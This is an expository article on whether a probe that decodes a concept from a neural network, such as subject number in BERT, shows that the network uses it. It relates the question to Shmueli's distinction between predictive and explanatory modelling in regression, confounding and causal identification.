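# Explaining versus predicting in interpretability: does a probe that predicts a concept show that the model uses it?

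## Three claims about a concept: decodable, encoded and used

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. One of its standard tools is the *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued many properties that probes can recover. They add that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

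A successful probe shows that a property can be predicted from a network's internals, but whether the network relies on that property is a causal question. Early probing work largely assumed that it did, according to the review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021).

### Layers, activations and probes

A language model takes in text and outputs probabilities for a missing or next word. The main example here is BERT, a 2018 model that fills in blanks. Given "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy", BERT assigns probabilities to "is", "are" and every other word in its vocabulary. The correct verb is "is" because the subject is "author", although the plural "teachers" is closer to the blank. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested BERT on sentences of this kind and found that it gave the correct verb a higher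 probability than the incorrect one 91.7% of the time.

This version of BERT has twelve layers between the text and the probabilities. Layer 0 turns each word into a vector of 768 numbers that depends only on the word and its place in the sentence. Every later layer computes a new vector at each position from the vectors at all positions in the layer below, so by the middle of the network the vector at the blank can contain information about any word in the sentence. The vector at a given layer and position, for a given input, is called an *activation*, written h.

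An activation h is a point in a space with 768 dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a list w of 768 weights, scaled to length one, and the product w·h = w₁h₁ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ is how far h extends along that direction. For example, in two dimensions, if h = (3, 1) and w = (0.8, 0.6), then w·h = 2.4 + 0.6 = 3. Subtracting four times w from h gives (−0.2, −1.4), which lowers the product to −1 and leaves the part of h at right angles to w unchanged.

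A *linear probe* consists of a direction w and a threshold. It predicts "singular" if w·h is high enough and "plural" if not. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, write the probe as a probability, σ(w·h + b), where w may now have any length, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and b sets the threshold. To train the probe, a researcher runs the network over labelled sentences, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b until the correct labels get high probability, while keeping the network's own weights fixed.

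A probe with 769 adjustable numbers can fit its training sentences partly by luck, so it should be judged by its *held-out accuracy*, the share of right answers on sentences not used in training. This accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the 50% expected from guessing when singular and plural subjects are equally common, or the 70% a probe would get by always answering "singular" when 70% of subjects are singular. Another common measure, *AUROC*, is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe with a badly placed threshold can have poor accuracy and an excellent AUROC.

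### What a high score leaves open

Suppose a probe predicts the subject's number from a middle layer of BERT with high held-out accuracy. Such probes are easy to obtain. Lasri and colleagues found that a linear probe on the nouns removes nearly all uncertainty about number in every layer. A probe on a masked verb has no information about number in layer 0, but by the middle layers it does almost as well as the probe on the nouns.

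The probe's result does not by itself show that BERT picks "is" because of the information the probe found. In *Under the Hood*, an early study of grammatical number in an LSTM (an older kind of network that processes a sentence one word at a time), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) took probe accuracy well above chance as evidence that the network was keeping track of number. They then tested this by intervening on the network, which many studies of the period did not do.

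In Belinkov's notation, a network f maps an input x to an output y, and a probe g maps the activation at layer l, written f_l(x), to a label z. Training and scoring g use only activations and labels, not the output y. If we replaced every layer above l with a function that answers "is" to every sentence, the probe's accuracy would not change. The accuracy therefore cannot show what the layers above l do with the activation.

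So there are three separate claims to make about a concept, meaning a labelled property of the input or situation:

- A concept is *decodable* from an activation if a probe predicts it from there better than chance on new examples.
- It is *encoded* if changing it in the input, with all else fixed, changes the activation.
- It is *used* if changing the part of the activation that encodes it, with all else fixed, changes the network's output.

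Decodability is a property of a set of examples. Encoding is about the causal path from the input to the activation, and use is about the path from the activation to the output.

A concept can be decodable where it is not encoded. In "The author that admires the teacher is happy", the verb "admires" agrees with "author" (a plural subject would take "admire"). Hao and Linzen point out that the verb therefore reveals the subject's number even to someone with no access to the subject. A probe on the layer 0 activation at "admires" can use this to predict the subject's number almost perfectly. But if only "author" is changed to "authors", that activation does not change, because in layer 0 it depends only on the word "admires" and its position. An ordinary test set would not expose this, because the sentence needed to test it, "The authors that admires the teacher is happy", is ungrammatical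 and so is missing from the data.

At the noun, number is encoded but not used in BERT's upper layers. Swapping "author" for "authors" changes the activation at that position, and number stays decodable there through the last layer. Lasri and colleagues removed the linearly decodable number information from the noun's activation, one layer at a time, and measured how far BERT's accuracy at verb agreement fell. It fell by 27 to 32 percentage points in layers 0 to 5, by 4 points in layer 8, and not at all from layer 9 upwards. Removing the information at the blanked-out verb instead caused almost no loss up to layer 8, but losses of 23 to 33 points in layers 10 to 12. By then the information that matters for the verb has passed from the noun to the blank. A probe on the noun in layer 10 would still predict number very accurately, even though the number information there no longer affects the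 choice of verb.

### Why use calls for an intervention

An *intervention* sets a variable, here an activation or part of one, to a chosen value and observes what follows. "Used" is a claim about an intervention: what the output would be if one part of the activation were different and the rest were the same. Running the network on ordinary sentences cannot provide that comparison. When the subject changes from singular to plural in ordinary text, the determiner, an embedded verb and the likely topic of the sentence may change too, and any of these could cause a change in the output.

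Hao and Linzen made the comparison by hand. They trained a linear probe for subject number and kept its direction b₁, then removed that direction from the data, trained another probe to get b₂, and so on up to k directions. If λⱼ is the extent of the activation along bⱼ, the edited activation is

h̃ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ).

With α = 1, the edit deletes the number information these directions carry. With α = 2, it reflects the activation, so the later layers should treat a singular subject as plural, and larger values push further in the same direction. Reversing number is a sharper test than deleting it because reversal should make BERT systematically choose "are" for singular subjects and "is" for plural ones. Deletion should lower accuracy to about 50%, which might also happen if the edit had simply broken something.

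With eight directions and α = 5, applied at every position in layer 8, the edit took BERT from 91.7% right to 84.6% wrong. The edit was also fairly specific. When applied to words other than nouns and verbs, it did not harm BERT's predictions of those words, whereas the same edit along eight random directions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 53. This is good evidence that BERT uses subject number in layer 8, and that its later layers depend on the directions the probes found.

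Negative results are harder to interpret, because an edit in one place can leave the output unchanged while the model uses the same information from elsewhere. When Hao and Linzen edited only the subject's position in layer 8, accuracy fell to 57.5%, a much weaker effect. In sentences where only the subject reveals its number, editing the subject alone in layers 0 to 6 took accuracy close to zero. But in sentences with an embedded verb such as "admires", editing the subject alone had no effect, and neither did editing the subject and the embedded verb together. Hao and Linzen infer that BERT spreads the information over several positions when a sentence contains several cues. Another possibility is that directions learned from nouns miss the number information in verbs, since Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes noun and verb number along different directions.

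Hao and Linzen accept that their method can never prove that BERT does *not* use a linear encoding of a feature, because their probes may have missed the relevant directions. The zeros that Lasri and colleagues found at the noun also cannot prove this. They show that verb agreement does not depend on the linear number information at that position from layer 9 upwards, but BERT may still use it there for something else, such as predicting a neighbouring word.

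### Harding's three conditions

Philosophers of cognitive science ask a related question about what it takes for a state inside a system to *represent* something instead of merely correlating with it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three conditions widely accepted in that field and ties each to an experiment on a network. The activations must carry information about the concept, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the concept.

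A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information about a concept, and the probe's loss gives a lower bound on how much. If singular and plural labels are balanced, the uncertainty about a label is one bit before anyone looks at the activation. The probe's expected loss, measured as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer, cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. An expected loss of 0.2 bits therefore guarantees that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. A high loss does not show that the information is absent, because the probe may have failed to find it.

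To test for use, Harding defines an intervention called *ablate*. It must make probes for the concept less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for every other concept roughly unchanged. The concept counts as used only if the network's output then gets worse. The definition refers to probes in the plural because nobody knows how the later layers extract number from an activation, and each successful probe is only a stand-in for one way they might do it. If an edit defeats only one probe, the later layers may still be able to extract number, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the concept is not used. An edit that removes too much can cause the opposite mistake. If an edit meant to remove number also scrambles the information about which word depends on which, BERT may give "wave" and "waves" similar probabilities in "The man with the children ___ at us". The experimenter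 will then attribute the worse output to the loss of number when it was caused by damage to syntax.

The output also has to get worse in the expected way. In Harding's example, a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the edit brings both to 50%, that is evidence that the model used grammatical number. If the model instead ends up with 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", its performance may well have dropped, but the edit changed the tense and left the preference for a singular verb intact.

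The test for misrepresentation runs in the opposite direction. A *correct* intervention moves the probes' predictions towards the true label, again leaving other concepts alone. If the output improves, the activation had the concept wrong, which differs from carrying no information about it. The LSTM experiments of Giulianelli and colleagues come close to an example. A probe on the network's upper layer predicted number with 90% accuracy on sentences where the network went on to prefer the right verb form, but with only 62% accuracy where it preferred the wrong one. When the researchers used their probes to adjust the activations just after the subject, the network's accuracy at agreement rose substantially. So at least some of its errors seem to have come from a wrong value for number, which the rest of the network then used as usual.

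Harding concedes that no experiment can check every probe or every other concept, and she offers her definitions as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees. The definitions also don't exactly match the three claims above. Her information condition amounts to decodability, and her use condition is close to "used", but none of her conditions requires the concept to be encoded. For example, the layer-0 activation at "admires" passes her information test for the subject's number, even though the subject does not affect that activation.

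### Prediction and explanation

The distinction between information and use matches one that statisticians make with much simpler models. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as using them to predict new or future observations. A predictive model needs only an association between its inputs and the outcome, and researchers judge it by its accuracy on held-out data. An explanatory model has to represent a causal relationship. Shmueli argues that the two goals call for different choices at every step, from collecting the data to evaluating the result.

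Shmueli's distinction between explaining and predicting applies directly to probes in neural networks, though she does not discuss them. Held-out probe accuracy is predictive power in her sense, while the claim that a network uses a concept is causal. Her main worry is that researchers in fields such as economics and psychology often assume that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. With probes, the temptation is instead to infer a causal explanation from good prediction.

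## Predictive fit and causal identification in regression

Regression is the standard setting for the distinction between explaining and predicting. A linear regression predicts an outcome y as a weighted sum β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … of measured variables, called *predictors*. The weights are called *coefficients*, and the usual fitting method, least squares, chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors on the data. Regression is also convenient because with two predictors we can calculate exactly how well a model predicts and how far its coefficients are from the true effects.

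Researchers can use the same fitted equation to describe, predict or explain. Suppose someone regresses income on years of schooling. The coefficient describes how much more people earn, on average, for each extra year of schooling. It also helps to predict the income of a person outside the data. And it may explain income, if an extra year of schooling would have raised that person's pay by this amount. Alongside explanatory and predictive modelling, Shmueli defines *descriptive modelling* as summarising the structure of the data compactly, with little or no reliance on a causal theory and without aiming at prediction. Of the three uses, only explanation concerns what would happen if someone's schooling changed.

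### Constructs, measurements and four contrasts

Causal theories are often about *constructs*, things that nobody can measure directly. Shmueli's example is a study of online shopping by Gefen, Karahanna and Straub, whose theory links shoppers' intention to buy to their trust in the seller and to how useful and easy to use they find the website. The data are measurements that stand in for these constructs, such as answers to a questionnaire. Shmueli writes the theory as 𝒴 = ℱ(𝒳), where 𝒳 and 𝒴 are constructs and ℱ is the causal relation between them, and the statistical model as E(Y) = f(X), where X and Y are measurements.

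An explanatory modeller wants f to match ℱ as closely as possible, because the conclusions are about ℱ. A predictive modeller uses f as a tool for predicting new values of Y well, and may not consider ℱ at all.

Shmueli draws four contrasts from this, the first between causation and association. Second, explanatory modellers build f from theory, whereas predictive modellers often let the data determine its form. Third, explanatory work is retrospective because it tests hypotheses the researcher already holds, while predictive work concerns new observations and can use only what will be known when the prediction is made. For example, this month's oil price may help to explain this month's air fares, but a forecaster can't use it without forecasting the oil price too. The fourth contrast, between bias and variance, takes a little algebra to explain.

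### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose that Y = f(x) + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A researcher fits a model f̂ to one sample and uses it to predict a new observation at x. The prediction f̂(x) depends on which sample the researcher happened to draw, so let m(x) be its average over all possible samples. The error then splits into three parts:

Y − f̂(x) = ε + [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − f̂(x)].

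Squaring this gives three squares and three cross products. The cross products average to zero, because the new noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the old sample, f(x) − m(x) is a fixed number, and m(x) − f̂(x) averages to zero by the definition of m. What remains is

E[Y − f̂(x)]² = σ² + [f(x) − m(x)]² + Var(f̂(x)),

or noise plus squared *bias* plus *variance*. Bias is the amount by which the model is wrong on average, and variance measures how much its predictions change from sample to sample.

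Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, give extreme examples of bias and variance. In the first, a researcher predicts an extraversion score of 15 for everyone. These predictions have no variance, because the data never change them, but their bias is probably large. In the second, a researcher fits a model with twenty weak predictors to data from fifty people. The model's R², the share of the variation in the outcome that its predictions account for, averages 0.45 on those fifty people but 0.02 on new ones, because the coefficients have mostly fitted noise, a problem known as *overfitting*.

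Explanatory modellers try to keep bias close to zero, because a biased f misstates the theory. Predictive modellers care only about total error, so they accept some bias if it reduces variance by more. This trade-off can sometimes be avoided. Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, points out that models with far more parameters than data points, including many neural networks, often achieve low bias without overfitting. However, people can no longer read an explanation off these models.

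### A wrong model that predicts better

In an appendix, Shmueli shows that a model with a causal variable missing can predict better than the correct model. Let the predictors fall into two groups, X₁ and X₂, where X₂ contains q variables with true coefficients β₂. A researcher who drops X₂ no longer has to estimate q coefficients, which reduces the variance, summed over the sample, by qσ². The price is a squared bias, which sums to β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂. In this expression H₁X₂ is the best linear prediction of X₂ from X₁, so (I − H₁)X₂ is the part of X₂ that X₁ cannot reproduce. The smaller model therefore predicts better when

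qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂.

Shmueli credits Wu, Harris and McAuley with the general result that the smaller model tends to predict better when the data are noisy, the omitted predictors have small coefficients, the predictors are highly correlated, or the sample is small.

A small example shows the effect on the coefficients. Suppose we have n = 50 observations, noise with standard deviation σ = 1, and two predictors, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each unit of x₂ raises y by 0.3. The other predictor, x₁, has no effect on y, directly or through x₂, but the two predictors have correlation r. If we drop x₂, q = 1 and the left side of the inequality is 1. The right side is 0.3² × 50 × (1 − r²), or 4.5(1 − r²).

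At r = 0.95 the right side is 0.44, so the model with x₁ alone predicts better than the correct model with both predictors. At r = 0.2 the right side is 4.3, so the correct model predicts better. The table gives results for r = 0.95. The error is the mean squared error for new outcomes at the same values of x₁ and x₂. The last row is for a method that comes up again below.

| Model | Expected coefficient of x₁ | Expected coefficient of x₂ | Prediction error |
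|---|---|---|---|
| No predictors | – | – | 1.090 |
| x₁ and x₂ (correct) | 0 | 0.300 | 1.040 |
| x₁ alone | 0.285 | – | 1.029 |
| x₂ alone | – | 0.300 | 1.020 |
| x₁ and x₂, ridge regression | 0.093 | 0.193 | 1.022 |

The differences look small because noise accounts for 1.000 of every figure in the last column. The model with x₁ alone removes 0.061 of the remaining 0.090, more than the 0.050 removed by the correct two-predictor model. But the model with x₁ alone gives x₁ an expected coefficient of 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, and x₁ has no effect on y. Anyone who read that coefficient as an effect would wrongly expect to raise y by changing x₁.

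The best choice would be x₂ alone, but a researcher can be sure of that only by already knowing that x₁ has no effect. With fifty observations and both predictors in the model at r = 0.95, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.45, larger than the effect of 0.3 the researcher is looking for. For a single dropped predictor, the inequality above holds exactly when the true coefficient is smaller than its standard error. At r = 0.2 the standard error is 0.14, so keeping x₂ improves prediction.

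With at least 114 observations, the ranking reverses and the correct model predicts better even at r = 0.95, but the incorrect model remains nearly as good. With unlimited data, the incorrect model's error would be 1.009, compared with 1.000 for the correct model, and its coefficient for x₁ would converge to 0.285 rather than zero.

If more than about a tenth of the variation in the recorded values of x₂ is measurement error, x₁ alone predicts y better than the recorded x₂ alone, however many observations there are. More generally, Del Giudice points out that a variable can contribute more to prediction merely because researchers measure it with less error.

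Shmueli attributes the difference between explaining and predicting to the gap between constructs and measurements. The example suggests that this gap is only part of the reason. Her appendix assumes that f captures ℱ correctly, and the wrong model still predicts better because the sample is small. The misleading coefficient would remain even with perfect measurement and unlimited data.

### Confounding and identification

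A *confounder* is a common cause of a predictor and the outcome. Suppose that the correlation in the example arises because x₂ influences x₁ as well as y. Then x₂ is a confounder, and a regression that leaves it out credits x₁ with part of its effect. In general, the expected coefficient of x₁ in the short regression is

β₁ + β₂δ,

where δ is the slope from a regression of x₂ on x₁. The second term is the *omitted-variable bias*. It disappears only if the missing variable has no effect on the outcome (β₂ = 0) or no linear relation to the included one (δ = 0). In the example β₁ is 0, β₂ is 0.3 and δ is 0.95, which gives the 0.285.

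Shmueli borrows an example from the economist Rainer Winkelmann, in which the hypothesis is that having health insurance makes people use more health services. The data record who has insurance and how often each person sees a doctor, but not their true state of health. If people in poor health are more likely to buy insurance and see doctors more often, then β₂ and δ have the same sign and the regression will overstate the effect of insurance.

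More data of the same kind would not show whether x₁ affects y. Suppose a researcher has unlimited data on x₁ and y from the example, with every variable following a normal distribution, and no record of x₂. The true account, in which x₁ has no effect and a hidden variable drives both, would fit the data. So would an account with no hidden variable, in which each unit of x₁ raises y by 0.285, and one in which y influences x₁. All three imply exactly the same joint distribution of x₁ and y, so no test on those data could separate them, but they do not all imply the same change in y if someone raised x₁ by one unit.

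A causal effect is *identified* when the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Here, data on x₁ and y alone do not identify the effect of x₁, because 0 and 0.285 both remain possible. A wide confidence interval is a different problem, since it narrows as the sample grows.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes p(y|x) for the distribution of y among cases where x happens to have a certain value, and p(y|do(x)) for its distribution if someone sets x to that value. In the example, the mean of y at x₁ = 1 is 0.285 under p(y|x₁) and 0 under p(y|do(x₁)). In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), Pearl argues that finding p(y|do(x)) requires experimental data or assumptions about what such data would show, even for someone who has a complete model of how all the variables vary together.

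One way to identify the effect is to measure the confounder and include it in the regression. With x₂ in the model, the expected coefficient of x₁ is 0, which is its true effect. This works only if no other confounder is missing, which cannot be established from the data. The estimate is also imprecise when the confounder and the predictor are closely correlated, which is why the standard error is 0.45.

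In a randomised experiment, the researcher does not need to know what the confounders are. Because the researcher assigns values of x₁ at random, nothing that existed beforehand can influence them. On average, δ is then zero for every omitted variable, so a regression of y on x₁ alone gives an unbiased estimate of the effect. With fifty observations and the same spread in x₁, the estimate's standard error would be about 0.15, a third of the standard error from the observational regression that includes x₂.

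The predictive model would do badly in the same experiment. Once x₁ no longer varies with x₂, predictions of 0.285x₁ have a mean squared error of 1.17, which is worse than the 1.09 from ignoring x₁ altogether. The model predicted well on earlier data because x₁ and x₂ were correlated, and the experiment removed that correlation.

Many researchers who want causal conclusions have no experimental data. Shmueli conjectures that social scientists who test causal hypotheses almost always apply association-based models, most often regression, to observational data. Their justification is that "the theory itself provides the causality". This works if the theory correctly lists the common causes and researchers measure them. A coefficient with the wrong sign can count against the theory, but one of the right size supports it only if the theory is right about the common causes.

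In one of her own cases, Lucking-Reiley and colleagues ran regressions on 461 eBay coin auctions and concluded that sellers who choose longer auctions get higher prices. They could not measure what made an auction attractive, such as its photographs and description. If sellers who take good photographs also tend to choose longer auctions, the coefficient for length includes some of the effect of the photographs. Setting each auction's length at random would avoid this problem.

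For prediction, however, Shmueli notes that observational data are sometimes better than "overly clean" experimental data, because they contain the uncontrolled factors and noise that will be present when the model is used. Someone who wants to forecast coin prices needs data from the actual market, where long auctions tend to have good photographs.

### How the goal changes the analysis

Explanatory and predictive modelling differ most clearly in the choice of variables. An explanatory modeller chooses variables by their place in the causal structure. Confounders belong in the model, and control variables must come before the cause in time. A predictive modeller only needs variables that are strongly associated with the outcome, have good data, and will be known when the prediction is due. In Shmueli's wine example, the barrel helps explain a wine's quality, but it cannot be used to predict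 that quality while the grapes are still on the vine.

Studies of eBay prices treat the number of bidders differently depending on whether they aim to explain or predict the price. Lucking-Reiley and colleagues left it out of their explanatory model because bidders' choices determine both it and the price. A forecast made during an auction can include the number of bidders so far, which helps predict the final price.

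Adding a variable can also make a causal estimate worse while improving the predictions. Del Giudice mentions *colliders*, variables that both the cause and the outcome influence. Suppose that x and y are unrelated and that c = x + y. A regression of y on x and c then predicts y perfectly, because y = c − x. A researcher who added c to improve the fit would therefore get a coefficient of −1 for x, although x has no effect on y.

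*Shrinkage* methods pull coefficients towards zero to reduce variance. Ridge regression, for example, minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. With a penalty weight of 5 (last row of the table), its error of 1.022 is much lower than that of ordinary least squares with the same two predictors, and almost as low as that from using x₂ alone. But it splits the effect of x₂ between the two correlated predictors, so x₁ gets an expected coefficient of 0.093 instead of 0, and x₂ gets 0.193 instead of 0.3. The lower error is a clear gain for forecasting, but both coefficients are now biased estimates of the effects.

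The lasso, a related method, penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. Del Giudice warns that, especially in small samples, the lasso tends to return models with few nonzero coefficients whether or not the true relationship involves only a few variables. Finding such a model is therefore weak evidence that only a few variables matter.

Strong correlation among predictors, or *multicollinearity*, is a serious problem for explanation but a minor one for prediction. In the example, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.95 increases the standard error of each coefficient from 0.14 to 0.45, but the prediction error of the two-predictor model stays at 1.040. When x₁ and x₂ nearly always move together, many pairs of coefficients give nearly the same predictions, so a forecaster can predict well without finding the right pair, but only while the correlation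 lasts.

Explanatory modellers also validate their models differently from predictive modellers. They check whether f represents ℱ, for example by testing for missing variables and checking that a questionnaire measures what it should. Predictive modellers look for overfitting by comparing performance on the fitting data with performance on held-out data. A held-out set drawn at random from the same source is a good check on overfitting, but it can't reveal confounding because it contains the same confounding. In the example, x₁ would keep its predictive value in every such test.

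Shmueli's account of the Netflix Prize illustrates several of these choices. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations. The winning entry combined many models and relied on compressed summaries of the ratings that were hard to interpret. The team found that knowing *which* films a customer had rated was useful, whatever the ratings were, while details such as a film's actors and director did not improve its best models. These details probably added little information beyond what was already in the ratings, so the result does not show that people don't care who is in a film.

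### Two kinds of power

Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two dimensions, so a model can be high or low on each, and she wants researchers to report both. Ptolemaic astronomy, which puts the Earth at the centre, remained useful for navigation long after astronomers had rejected it as an explanation. Her example of the opposite case is the theory of evolution, a scientific advance whose predictive accuracy researchers cannot test.

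Galit Shmueli's main complaint is that researchers infer predictive power from explanatory fit. She cites an ecology article that used R² to measure how well its model could predict where forest beetles live, and a medical study that compared how well depression predicts heart disease and stroke by using effect estimates from the same sample its model was fitted to. She and Otto Koppius searched 1,072 articles published between 1990 and 2006 in two leading information-systems journals. They found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, only seven of which used proper predictive modelling or testing.

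R² on the fitting sample is a poor guide to either predictive power or causal strength. It can greatly overstate predictive power, as in the case of twenty predictors and fifty people. It also does not measure causal strength, since the model with x₁ alone has a positive R² and no causal content. Shmueli similarly writes that explanatory power is usually impossible to assess for a model built purely to predict. Without a causal theory behind the model, measures like R² show only the level of association.

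Despite this complaint, she values prediction and thinks many sciences neglect it. Predictive models can pick out patterns in large datasets that no theory had suggested, and so lead to new causal hypotheses or improve existing explanatory models. They help researchers develop new measures and compare different ways of measuring the same construct. Researchers can also use predictive accuracy to compare rival theories on a common scale and to check whether a theory is relevant to practice. Finally, predictive accuracy provides a benchmark for explanation, since there is something left to explain if the best available predictive model does far better than the best explanatory one.

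### Can prediction test an explanation?

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction differ only in timing. On their view, to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and the circumstances beforehand, and someone who had made the same derivation earlier would have predicted the event. A standard objection is that a falling barometer lets people predict a storm but does not explain it. A drop in air pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the storm, so the barometer is similar to x₁.

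The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known modern case for prediction in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He described nature as a black box that turns inputs x into outputs y. The obvious way to judge a model is to give it the same inputs and see how close its outputs are to nature's. Breiman accused his colleagues of assuming a simple model, checking it with weak tests, and then drawing conclusions about the model's mechanism as if it were nature's. He also claimed that higher predictive accuracy goes with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism.

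His main example is a set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, lowered this to 17.4%, and variables 7 and 11 appeared most important based on its coefficients. But a model with only those two had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an error rate of 12.3%, and variables 12 and 17 stood out as important in it. A forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both was no better.

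The example supports part of Breiman's claim. A test on held-out patients showed that logistic regression had extracted too little from the data for anyone to trust its ranking of the variables. The example gives much less support to the idea that the accurate model reveals a mechanism. Variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated, and Breiman calls them surrogates for each other. The forest's accuracy does not show which of them affects survival, if either does. Both might be signs of how far the disease has progressed.

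Breiman describes a more general version of this difficulty. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of thirty, and many of the resulting models may have errors within 1% of the lowest while differing greatly in which variables they imply are important. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same events. He concluded that statisticians should combine many models. But if many models predict equally well and imply different mechanisms, predictive accuracy cannot show which mechanism is right.

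Bradley Efron and David Cox replied to Breiman in the same issue. Efron objected that prediction by itself is only occasionally sufficient, and that most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes. Cox agreed that the success of a theory is best judged by its ability to predict in new contexts, and accepted that a purely empirical method may be best for tasks like short-term flood forecasting. But people often want predictions for conditions that differ from those in the data, such as Cox's example of how cutting the medical use of X-rays by a tenth would affect cancer rates. A model that has captured only associations under current practice may predict badly under the new conditions, just as the model with x₁ alone does once somebody sets x₁ at random.

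Yarkoni and Westfall make a more moderate case for prediction. They argue that psychology has produced elaborate causal stories that often fail to hold up in new samples. To them, trying several analyses and reporting the most pleasing one is another form of overfitting, in which the researcher, as well as the model, fits the noise. Testing on held-out data is a good defence against both kinds of overfitting. They still regard well-designed randomised experiments as the gold standard for causal conclusions, and recommend prediction as a practice that will improve explanations in the long run.

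One of Yarkoni and Westfall's examples also shows why the experiments remain necessary. A European study of 692 adolescents used brain scans, genes and behaviour at 14 to predict binge drinking at 16, with at most 70% accuracy against 55% by chance. The study left out smoking at 14 because it predicted binge drinking too well, with a correlation of 0.75. Yarkoni and Westfall note that a clinician could have done almost as well as the full model by asking the teenagers whether they smoked. That question is a very efficient way to forecast binge drinking, but its accuracy is no reason to think that persuading a 14-year-old to quit smoking would prevent binge drinking two years later.

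Failure on held-out data therefore counts against a causal theory, because an association that disappears in new samples may never have existed. But it does not refute the theory. In the two-predictor example, the true effect of x₂ accounts for only about 8% of the variation in y, so a correct explanation predicts poorly, and at r = 0.95 it predicts worse than an incorrect one. Success on held-out data shows that the association is real in that population, but not what produces it.

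Del Giudice uses the term *prediction-explanation fallacy* for the uncritical use of prediction-optimised models as explanations. This is the reverse of the error Shmueli complains about, and it is the one that matters for probes. He thinks such readings can be right, but that researchers have to justify them case by case. His notion of explanation is broader than Shmueli's because it includes careful description of how variables relate.

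Predicting the result of an intervention would directly test a causal claim. The statistician Ying Nian Wu made this point to Pearl in an exchange of letters, arguing that all models are about prediction and that a causal model simply predicts p(y|do(x)), where the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. Pearl replied that grouping all models together hides what matters most, namely which questions a model can be used to answer and where the information to answer them comes from. The two positions are compatible. Causal claims do have predictive consequences, as Wu says, but Pearl is right that holding out part of an observational dataset can't test them.

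In *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, Hofman and colleagues (2021) classify research along two dimensions, as Shmueli does. Theirs are how far the work aims to identify and estimate causal effects and how much attention it gives to testing predictions. They call for more *integrative modelling*, which does both. In the example with x₁ and x₂, an integrative modeller would first predict how much y changes when x₁ rises by one unit, then raise x₁ by that amount in a randomly chosen half of the cases and compare the two halves. The model with x₁ alone predicts well on held-out data, but here it would predict a change of 0.285 when the actual change is close to zero.

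## What a probe's accuracy measures

A probe is a regression that predicts a concept from a network's activations. Its accuracy on held-out examples therefore measures prediction, like the accuracy of the model with x₁ alone. But probing differs from ordinary regression in two ways. First, the regression does not include the network's output, although any claim that the network uses the concept is about that output. Second, researchers can run experiments on the network, while social scientists can rarely do so on an economy.

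### From activations to a score

Belinkov's notation distinguishes two datasets. Developers train the network f on the original dataset D_O, which pairs each input x with an output y. The probing dataset D_P pairs inputs with the labels z that the probe g learns to predict. In Belinkov's example, f classifies the sentiment of a text while g predicts the part of speech of its words.

Suppose a researcher probes a network for the tense of a sentence's main verb. They store one vector for each sentence in D_P, perhaps by averaging the activations over positions. The labels come from human annotators or software such as a parser, and labeling mistakes limit the accuracy a probe can reach. The researcher then splits D_P into three parts, fits g on one, uses another to choose settings such as the penalty on large weights, and measures g's accuracy on the third. If "walked" occurs in both the training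 and the test sentences, the probe can get the test sentence right by matching the word to its training label, so a careful researcher keeps the test verbs out of the training data.

The probe's accuracy depends on g, f, D_O and D_P, so it is not a property of the network alone. Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low. For a low reference point, researchers use the accuracy of always giving the most common label, of a probe on static word embeddings (one fixed vector per word, whatever the context), or of a probe on a copy of f with random weights. For a high one, they use human accuracy or the accuracy of a model trained from scratch to predict z from x. If static embeddings gave 87 and a dedicated model gave 98, a score of 87.8 would show that layer l adds very little beyond the words themselves.

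### Where probing departs from Shmueli's scheme

Probing counts as predictive modelling in Shmueli's terms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of interpretability, also classes it as a method for answering observational questions. Shmueli listed natural language processing among the fields that focus on prediction and have little connection to causal explanation, but probing researchers in that field have used its predictive tools to ask causal questions.

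Her distinction between constructs and measurements applies only to a probe's labels, which are imperfect measurements of constructs such as tense and truth. The researcher can read the activations directly, as the exact numbers that the later layers receive. Even ℱ, the causal relation that a social scientist has to guess at, is fully specified by the network's weights, but the researcher lacks a description of it in terms of concepts.

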